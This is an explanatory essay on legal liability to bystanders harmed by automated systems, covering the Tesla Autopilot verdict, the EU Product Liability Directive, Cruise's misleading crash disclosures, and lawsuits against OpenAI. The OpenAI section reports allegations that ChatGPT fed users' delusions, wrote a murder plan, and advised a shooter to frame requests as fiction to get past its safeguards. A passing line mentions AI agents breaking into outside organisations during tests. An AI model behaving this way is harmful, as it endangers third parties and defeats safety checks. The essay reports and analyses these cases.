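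Causation was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Cummings conceded that she could not know whether McGee would have picked up his phone in a car without Autopilot, and people often drop phones in ordinary cars. Bloom nevertheless let the claim go ahead, reasoning that an injury can have several legal causes and that Tesla's design need only have been a substantial one. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot makes drivers complacent and that McGee would probably have paid more attention without it.

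Tesla's own motion contains a partial answer to its argument about driver misuse. While developing Autopilot, Tesla's engineers considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use the system on unsuitable roads. McGee did both. A manufacturer cannot prevent every misuse, but it is reasonable to expect more of one that predicted the misuse and recorded the same customer committing it 23 times.

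Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* presents the case as raising an old question in product liability about how far companies must go to make their products foolproof. People can reasonably disagree about how much protection a reckless user deserves when he injures only himself. A woman standing by the road has a stronger claim, because she cannot protect herself by reading the manual, and the company can limit how customers use the product.

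### Deterring useful technology

Tesla and its supporters also say that the verdict will discourage safety features. They argue that any feature, even a seatbelt, may make a few drivers more reckless, and that manufacturers held liable for that recklessness might abandon improvements that save many more lives. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, cites evidence that driver-assistance systems are associated with fewer crashes and insurance claims.

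That evidence concerns driver assistance in general, so it cannot show that Autopilot's design was reasonable. The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and check the driver more closely, not to abandon it. Tesla replied that such a restriction would deny drivers a safety feature on other roads, and that the benefits were speculative.

Later events support both sides. Years after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla responded with a recall. Cummings thought the updated system would "probably" have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day. But the regulator has since counted 20 crashes in recalled cars, so better monitoring may achieve less than she hoped.

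The objection is much stronger against the punitive damages than against the compensation. The $42.57 million pays for harm that two people and their families suffered, and a developer that cannot cover its share leaves strangers to bear losses its product helped cause. The $200 million goes beyond compensation and is hard for a company to predict. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages in another fatal Autopilot crash. It held that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it.

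Before the trial, Bloom distinguished *Banner* partly because the plaintiffs in her case had evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. Tesla answers that the records in the two cases were essentially the same, and that much of this evidence was later ruled out for punitive purposes. The cases also differ in who was killed. The man who died in *Banner* was driving the Tesla, so the warnings gave him at least some chance to protect himself, but the warnings to McGee gave Benavides no such chance. The warnings may show that Tesla cared about safety, but they are weaker evidence of concern for people outside the car.

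### The appeal

On 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside (Insurance Journal, 2026) and upheld the whole award. According to Electrek, she thought the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The three attorneys general, Washington Legal Foundation and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Chamber, a business lobby, lists the case as pending.

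Florida's legislature may also limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. A bill to do so died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

For other non-users, the court's ruling on causation matters more than the size of the punitive damages. Bystanders can still recover a developer's share of their losses if the court cuts those damages. But if it decides that McGee was the only legal cause, bystanders in Florida's federal courts will struggle to recover anything from a developer whenever the driver was reckless, even if the developer foresaw the recklessness and had a way to limit it.

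## The EU Product Liability Directive: compensation without proof of fault

In Florida, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because the jury put most of the blame on the driver. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will soon make the manufacturer of a defective product liable to the victim for the full amount, even if someone else helped cause the harm. The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from that person. With the Florida figures, Tesla would have owed $129 million instead of $42.57 million, although the directive does not provide for punitive damages like those the jury awarded.

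A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still govern earlier products. Bystanders could already claim under the old rules without proving that anyone was careless. The new directive changes two things for them by counting software as a product and requiring courts to help them with evidence.

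An invented crash shows how the new rules work. In June 2027 a man is cycling home through Leipzig when a delivery robot turns across the cycle lane and knocks him down. He breaks his collarbone, misses six weeks of work and has to replace his bicycle. A supermarket chain runs the robot. A Dutch company built it with a navigation model from an American developer, sold it to the chain in February and updated its software in May.

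### What the cyclist can claim for

"Any natural person" (a human being rather than a company) has a right to compensation, so it doesn't matter that the cyclist bought nothing. The companies cannot limit his claim by contract, and member states cannot cap it.

The injured cyclist can recover his medical costs and lost wages, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. Damage to psychological health counts only if it is medically recognised, so a diagnosed anxiety disorder would qualify but a few weeks of nervousness when cycling would not. *Neue Produkthaftung*, by the Austrian blogger and software maker Januschewsky (2026), notes that the new rules drop the old €500 threshold, so he can claim for the bicycle however little it was worth. If he were a courier who used the bicycle only for work, he would get nothing for it. The rule for data is stricter. If the crash destroyed his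 phone, he could claim for the phone even if he sometimes worked on it, but not for lost files that he used partly for work.

The old rules would also have covered the robot, because it is a physical object. The bigger change concerns standalone software. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide judges but do not bind them. These treat software as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and companies providing AI systems as manufacturers. A patient injured by a defective sepsis model could therefore claim against its maker, which would be difficult in most American courts.

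Information is not a product under the directive, however, and the recitals give the content of e-books as an example. A chatbot's dangerous medical advice is information, but software generated it. The directive does not settle which fact matters, so courts will have to decide.

### Defects, updates and learning

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges have to consider what the public may expect, not what the supermarket expected when it bought the robot. This suits people who never used the product better than Florida's consumer-expectation test does. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable lapses in users' attention. A carmaker would therefore benefit much less from having told the driver to watch the road.

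The cyclist cannot win just by showing that a competitor's robots brake sooner. He also gets nothing if the robot that hit him was as safe as the public could expect, although Fletcher would still compensate him.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that can still send updates to a robot controls it. If the May update made the robot slower to recognise bicycles, the Dutch company is liable even though the robot was sound in February.

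The same applies to anything the robot learns after sale. According to the recitals, a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" stays liable for any harm this causes. If an update or continued learning changes the product substantially, it counts as a new product from that date, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

The development risk defence could weaken this rule. A company escapes liability if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Developers may argue that nobody could have predicted what a trained model would do, but such models are well known to behave unpredictably. The defence also takes account of what people learn while the company still controls the product, so once researchers expose a fault during that period, the company can no longer claim that it was undiscoverable.

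Another difficulty arises when an owner fails to install a safety update, because lawmakers did not want manufacturers to be liable in that case. If the supermarket ignored a fix from the Dutch company, the cyclist might lose his claim against the manufacturer and have to prove instead that the supermarket was careless.

### Who pays

The cyclist can claim against the Dutch company for any defect in the robot or its components. If a defect in the navigation model made the robot defective, he can also claim against the American developer. Each would be liable for the full amount, and they would have to settle their shares between themselves. This removes much of the blame-shifting that worries Hopkins and colleagues.

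The developer owes nothing if the defect lay in the robot's design or in the Dutch company's instructions to the developer. Developers of general-purpose models will probably use this defence often, since other companies decide what to build with their models.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are also liable. If it has neither, the victim can claim against a company that stores and dispatches the product. A shop that sold the product becomes liable if it cannot name a responsible EU company or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request. A victim who knows only which shop sold the product can therefore start there.

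The supermarket is not liable under the directive just for using the robot. It would count as a manufacturer if it presented the robot as its own product, or substantially modified it and put it back into service. A robotaxi firm that builds its own cars is already a manufacturer.

### Getting the evidence

The cyclist has a witness, hospital records and a photograph of the robot, but the Dutch company has the sensor logs. He would have to sue to use the directive's right to evidence, which applies only once a case is in court. Any earlier access depends on national law.

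After suing, the cyclist must present enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The witness and photograph should be enough, since he does not have to prove anything yet. The judge must then order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The cyclist might ask for the logs from the minute before the crash, the results of tests with bicycles before the May update, and records of similar collisions. A request for all the company's source code would probably fail as disproportionate.

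If the company objects that the documents contain trade secrets, the judge can restrict who reads them or allow only redacted copies. The judge can also order the company to present its evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, this can include compiling new documents from existing records, so the company might have to produce a timeline of what the robot detected as well as the raw data. The company can also demand evidence from the cyclist, such as the speed recorded on their bike computer.

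If the company fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The threat of that presumption would have helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, who needed an outside researcher to recover Tesla's crash data. However, the rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and sometimes a company has none. A court can also presume a defect if the product lacks logging that EU or national law requires. Where no law requires logs, a company may even benefit from recording little, because it then has little to disclose.

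### Presuming a defect and its effects

Normally the cyclist must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot that drove straight into a stationary cyclist in daylight might count, but one that misjudged a turn, as human drivers do, probably would not. If the cyclist establishes a defect and his injury is typical of such defects, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

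Another presumption applies when the company hands over everything and the victim still cannot prove what went wrong. Suppose the logs show that the navigation model estimated a 38% chance that the object ahead was a cyclist, and the robot brakes only at 50% or more. The company blames the low sun, which it says would have blinded any camera. Nobody can work out why the model gave that estimate.

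The cyclist has to persuade the court that proving his case is excessively difficult, in particular because of its technical complexity. The recitals list machine learning as a relevant factor, and under them he does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. He also has to show that a defect is likely, that it is likely to have caused the crash, or both, depending on what he cannot prove. He could cite the nine similar collisions the company recorded in the weeks after the May update, compared with only one before it.

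The court must then presume what he could not prove, but the company can try to rebut the presumption. The company might show that he came out from behind a van so late that even a robot that recognised him at once would have hit him.

The directive does not define "likely". Suppose it means more than 50%, and that the court would ordinarily want to be 90% sure of each point. If there is a 70% chance that the robot was defective and a 60% chance that such a defect would have caused the crash, the cyclist would ordinarily lose. With the presumptions he wins unless the company rebuts them, even though the chance that a defect caused his injury is only 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

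Companies may consider that unfair, but according to the recitals, manufacturers are better informed than victims, and a company with evidence in its favour can produce it. This argument is weaker when a small firm has bought a model from another company and understands it no better than the victim does.

The presumptions can get the cyclist compensation without an explanation. A company that would find it expensive to investigate why its robot misread the scene can pay him instead. Someone who wants an explanation but has not suffered damage the directive covers has no right to evidence under it.

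### States that are late

The directive helps the cyclist only if his country has written it into national law. Germany's parliament did so on 8 October 2026, according to Januschewsky. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only three of the 27 member states as finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

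Some states with drafts will also miss the deadline. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, but the law's proposed starting date is 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

In a country that had not yet passed a law implementing the directive, someone injured by a robot generally could not rely on the directive against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allowed. The victim could also sue the state for the delay, but that is a poor substitute for a claim against the manufacturer.

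Member states' drafts also differ in content. Denmark's lets courts order companies to compile new documents, while Finland's covers only the presentation of existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing, according to the lawyers Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Finland's limit is hard to reconcile with the directive's recital on new documents. But its draft also drops the development risk defence, and Reed Smith thinks the wording may make the presumptions easier to trigger in complex cases.

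### Harms the directive leaves out

Many of the people and organisations that AI systems harm have no claim under the directive:

| Non-user | Harm | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist hit by a robot | Broken collarbone, wrecked bicycle | Yes, if a defect caused the crash |
| Café owner whose doorway a robot blocks | An afternoon's takings | No, because this is pure economic loss |
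| Applicant rejected by biased software | A job | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| Man whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal | His reputation | No, unless he develops a recognised psychological illness, and perhaps not then |
| Company whose servers a model breaks into | Repairs and lost business | No, because only human beings can claim |

The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the Dutch company had built its robot on a volunteer's free navigation model, the cyclist could claim against the company for a defect in the model, but not against the volunteer. If a hobbyist had built the robot for fun from the same model, no manufacturer would be liable under the directive.

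Lawmakers had some reason to limit liability, since one faulty scoring model could affect millions of people. Still, it is strange that the cyclist can recover the price of a cheap bicycle while the rejected applicant gets nothing for missing out on a job.

The applicant may have a claim under discrimination law, or under data protection law, which has its own rights to explanation. But he doesn't get the directive's help with evidence. He needs that help at least as much as the cyclist does because, unlike the cyclist, who knows that a robot hit him, he may not know what harmed him.

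The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's co-authors, argues that American courts should extend negligence to some of the economic and emotional harm caused by foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. This could help the café owner and the company with the hacked servers, since negligence does not depend on whether software is a product or whether the claimant is human. It would also limit what developers owe, because they would pay only when careless.

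Victims would have to prove that carelessness, though, and courts would need to decide which losses count. A minority of American courts already require victims to belong to an identifiable group. That test might work for people a model has scored, but it would not work for everyone who loses business when a widely used model fails.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped some of these people. Victims who had to prove fault under national law could have obtained evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault led to the system's harmful output. The law would not have created new kinds of compensable harm, so the café owner would still have lost wherever national law rejects claims for pure economic loss. But the applicant and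 the hacked company might have used it.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has defended the withdrawal after lawmakers called for the proposal to be revived. The disagreement peaked in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations during companies' tests.

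Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that if a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and do not call it innovative. The new product liability rules already treat software much like a charger, so her comparison is a weak argument for another law. Her demand that liability cover testing and development is stronger, because a developer can escape liability under the Product Liability Directive by proving that it had neither put a model on the market nor put it into service, which may be true of a model still in testing.

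Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main law on AI, parts of which are not yet in force. Wanting to see how those parts work before adding more rules is reasonable. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

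The AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but it does not compensate victims. If the Commission fined a developer whose model broke into a firm's servers, the money would go to public funds, and the firm would still have to pay for its own repairs.

The split does not exactly follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that the lawmakers who see gaps include Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

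### The British alternative

The UK is no longer in the EU, so it does not have to adopt the directive. In its July 2026 statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers existing negligence law sufficient. If the crash had happened in Leeds, the cyclist could still claim under strict liability because the robot is a tangible product, but a patient injured by a stand-alone sepsis model would have to prove that someone was careless.

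English law has some advantages for non-users. Both companies and individuals can sue in negligence, and courts can order wide disclosure, sometimes before a case begins. English judges decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a presumption that applies once a defect is "likely" would help the patient less than it helps claimants in countries that require near certainty. Her main difficulty would be showing what a careful developer would have noticed in a model that her own expert may be unable to explain, which she would not need to do in Germany.

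## The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi: what the company disclosed

A victim who sues may eventually see a company's records. Until then, she depends on what the company discloses voluntarily or because regulators require it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman in San Francisco, and within a day the company had to explain what happened to several regulators and the press. Cruise was both the developer and the deployer of the car, and General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of the company.

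### The crash

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, the woman entered a crossing against a red light and paused in front of a Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane. An empty Cruise car in that lane braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour with her trapped underneath. The Nissan's driver fled. The police considered that driver most at fault but also cited the woman for a traffic violation.

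Most of the detail comes from a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for Cruise and GM, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but did not interview any regulators.

Cruise had a plausible defence for its car's first impact with the woman, because another driver had thrown her into the car's path. That defence did not cover dragging her 20 feet afterwards, so the dragging was probably the most important fact for any claim she had against the company.

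### Why the car moved again

California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a safe state to fall back on when something goes wrong. After a minor collision, Cruise's cars did this by pulling over, which makes sense after a scrape with another car but not when someone may be under the wheels.

Cruise admitted in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over. The car also failed to detect the woman underneath it, as the U.S. Attorney's Office explained in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), so nothing overrode the order. The car stopped only when it detected interference with a tyre. Otherwise it could have kept looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

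On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". A month later Cruise recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems and said new software would have kept the car still.

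Cruise also hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the root cause of the crash. Exponent's 86-page analysis is the fullest public explanation, but the published version is redacted (Koopman, 2024). Cruise's lawyers said the redactions protect confidential business information.

### What Cruise knew by the next morning

Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. It showed that early news stories were wrong to blame the robotaxi for the first collision. The fire department's statement had not mentioned the Nissan. Executives had a fair complaint and spent much of the night trying to correct these accounts.

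Evidence of the dragging was already arriving, however:

- **Night of 2 October:** A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Photographs from the scene were in a company database by 2:23 am.
- **3 October, 3:45 am:** Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath.
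- **6:00 am:** More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting that discussed it.
- **6:28 am:** Staff received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras, which included the dragging.
- **6:45 am:** Senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to amend the company's public statement.

One person involved recalled that the leaders thought Cruise would lose credibility if it edited the statement. The communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely as soon as it hit the woman, although senior members of the team now knew this was false. CNBC and ABC News published versions of the claim that morning. The head of communications later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

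Vogt reportedly wanted to avoid showing the woman's injuries, which is a good reason to withhold the video. But Cruise could have said in one sentence that the car had dragged her.

### What officials learned, and when

Cruise's staff planned to play the full video to officials and let them ask questions. They did not plan to point out the dragging themselves.

| Audience | First briefing | When Cruise disclosed the dragging |
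|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 3 October, 9:05 am: full video over a poor connection | Nobody from Cruise mentioned it. An adviser reportedly noticed that the car moved again |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | 3 October, 10:30 am: video failed before the dragging | Video sent at 1:40 pm that day. First written account on 2 November, in the recall notice |
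| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 3 October, 11:30 am: the two sides dispute what Cruise showed | Video sent on 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | 3 October, about 12:30 pm: phone call that left it out | Video sent on 19 October, with written answers that mentioned the pullover but not the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3 October, 3:30 pm: full video without technical problems | At the same meeting, when officials asked |
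| Press | From the night of 2 October: shorter video and an account that left it out | Company blog post on 24 October |

Before the NHTSA meeting, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. During the meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept failing, and at least two participants recalled that he paused the video at the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. The danger of moving a car with a pedestrian underneath also came up, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that this car had done so.

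The DMV denies that Cruise showed it the dragging. According to CalMatters (2023), Cruise insisted it had played the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, whose officials were also at the meeting, backed the DMV. Quinn Emanuel thought the full video was probably played but may have frozen at the crucial point. Two employees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved afterwards that the DMV hadn't noticed. When the DMV asked for the footage, Cruise first showed it a different edit, without the camera angles that showed the pullover most clearly.

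City officials got a direct answer because the video played properly and someone asked the right question. Officials should not have to rely on either to learn of a serious injury.

NHTSA's rules required a written description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the people asked to approve it included a company lawyer who did know. Cruise filed it at 2:37 pm on 3 October without mentioning the dragging. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, "in particular" on the woman. Someone replied that there was no news, meaning about her health, and the paralegal told NHTSA that nothing had changed. No crash report described the dragging until the update filed on 3 November, after GM had pressed Cruise to include it.

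### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. The best evidence against intentional deception is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours.

Ten months after the lawyers' report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial, so the admission does not settle what each employee intended. But it is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' account of a series of mistakes. The statement to the press was false whatever anyone intended, and people who knew better kept repeating it.

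Dan Luu, who published a detailed summary of the lawyers' report, thinks Cruise was probably more open than most big technology companies would have been. He sees a clash between their culture and that of industries where mistakes kill people. That may explain Cruise's behaviour, but a company that puts two-tonne vehicles on public roads is in one of those industries.

### The suspension and the fines

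Robotaxis in California need permission from two state agencies with overlapping powers, as the San Francisco City Attorney pointed out in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The DMV issues permits to test and deploy driverless cars, and the CPUC regulates passenger services.

The DMV must suspend a testing permit immediately if public safety requires it, and can suspend one if a company's act or omission creates an unreasonable risk. A company can lose its deployment permit if it misrepresents safety information. On 24 October, California DMV (2023) suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit, citing both the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it, and it suspended the deployment permit the same day. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the request would not lift the suspension. Cruise soon paused its driverless cars across the country.

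The financial penalties came later and were smaller:

- The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, as Transport Topics reported in *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had originally offered $75,000.
- Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million for its incomplete reports and had to report regularly on its operations for at least two years.
- In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.

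The penalties total $2,112,500, all for failures of disclosure and payable to government bodies. The consent order gives no rights to anyone else. Cruise compensated the woman separately, in a settlement that press reports in May 2024 put at between $8 million and $12 million. Vogt had already resigned, and Cruise had dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its workforce, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

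None of these proceedings required Cruise to tell the woman what had happened. Cruise asked its lawyers to examine what it had told regulators, officials and the media, but not what it had told her. On 5 October *Forbes* asked Cruise about the dragging, and the company decided not to respond. The next day the magazine published the first public report of the dragging, with a local politician as its source.

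### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA has since amended the rule Cruise broke. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, covers cars that drive themselves and driver-assistance systems like Tesla's Autopilot that both steer and control speed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the order as one of the first steps under a federal framework that also aims to speed up the development of automated vehicles.

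A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash had one of these results:

- Someone died or went to hospital for treatment.
- A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- An airbag deployed.
- A vehicle had to be towed away, if the crash involved a self-driving car.

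The company has five calendar days after learning of the crash to report it, compared with one day when Cruise filed its report. News stories and legal claims count as notice even if the company has not verified them, so a letter from an injured person can start the five-day period. Companies must also report less serious self-driving car crashes that damage property, including any with damage likely to exceed $1,000, generally by the 15th of the following month.

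Companies no longer have to file a fixed ten-day update. A company must now update a serious crash report by the 15th of the month after it learns something materially new, so it could learn a fact on 1 July and not report it until 15 August. This rule arguably doesn't cover facts the company already knew but left out, although a separate instruction tells it to contact NHTSA about errors as soon as possible. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

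Allowing a company five days to report gives it more time to check its facts, which is a reasonable trade for a slower first report. The extra time would not have fixed Cruise's report, because the company had known about the dragging for hours when it filed.

NHTSA intends to publish most of what it receives. Companies may ask it to withhold only three items:

1. The version of the automated system.
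2. Whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for.
3. The written narrative of the crash, or parts of it.

They have to justify each request, and NHTSA can refuse. But these are some of the facts an injured person most needs. The second was central to the Benavides case, in which the family argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

A company sends its reports only to NHTSA. The order does not require it to notify the injured person, give her a copy or answer her questions. She can look for the public version if she knows it exists.

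The order does not cover near misses either, because a crash requires physical impact. In August 2026 a two-year-old girl fell on a San Francisco crossing in front of an approaching robotaxi run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Her father said the car nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet of her, while Waymo said it would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). The order does not require Waymo to file a report that might help settle the disagreement.

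### Two Waymo crashes in July 2026

A crash in Miami Beach in July 2026 began much like the San Francisco one, with a human driver hitting someone. The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, reproduces Waymo's account to NHTSA in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. A Waymo car had slowed to a stop when another car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist. The bicycle flew into the front of the Waymo, and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries.

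Waymo's account is fuller, though Waymo had five days to report this and Cruise filed its first report about 17 hours after its crash. Waymo reported what its car was doing beforehand, how the bicycle reached it, and that the car was stationary and driving itself at the time. Cruise's first report left out the dragging, the part of the crash for which its car was most clearly responsible.

In its narrative, Waymo does not mention whether its car moved after the impact. The car probably stayed where it was, but after the Cruise crash in San Francisco, Waymo should have addressed this. The public version also omits the day and the street names, presumably for privacy, but the cyclist could still recognise the crash from the city, the month and the time, 8:56 pm.

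Later that month, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo carrying passengers. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* compares Waymo's report with local news. Waymo reported that the pedestrian was seriously injured, and that two of its riders also alleged injuries and one of them went to hospital. The television station ABC7, citing police, reported that a woman was critically injured and four other people were treated at the scene.

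Waymo had to report this crash even though its car never touched the pedestrian. The car's cameras may have recorded the driver who did, and that footage could help her prove a claim against him. The order does not require Waymo to tell her about any footage.

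## Victims of violence by chatbot users: the suits against OpenAI

Some people who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, have gone on to kill, and victims and their relatives are suing the company. Some of their claims concern what ChatGPT wrote to the attackers, and others concern what OpenAI knew and did not pass on.

### Four attacks

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The man accused, Phoenix Ikner, allegedly had long conversations with ChatGPT about how to use his gun most effectively (Lior, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*). The widow of one of those killed is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the attack. Reese Gourley, who was injured in the attack, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan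 fatal campus attack*).

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in California that December. The estate alleges that over months of conversation ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's delusions of a conspiracy against him and encouraged him to see his mother as part of it. The conversations he had posted online included no plan to kill her. The estate said OpenAI had refused to hand over the complete record of his conversations.

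A suit filed in autumn 2026, still at an early stage, concerns a North Carolina woman. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it.

The largest group of suits concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed calling the police and decided not to. She opened a second account, which OpenAI disclosed only after the shooting.

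By November, victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district had filed 41 suits, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a police referral, which at the time required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

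Families and survivors also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooter. *Mother Jones*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting shooting scenarios as fiction. ChatGPT also reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and suggested improvements (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

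OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent material. OpenAI says she disliked the new version, wrote that she would use another company's AI, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). These figures support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT did not simply go along with her. But the refusals may also help the plaintiffs show what the company should have known, because ChatGPT had detected a problem each time it refused.

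### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The law does not generally require people to stop others from committing crimes. A man who overhears a stranger in a bar planning a murder and tells no one has behaved terribly, but the victim's family cannot sue him for negligence, because he owed the victim no duty of care.

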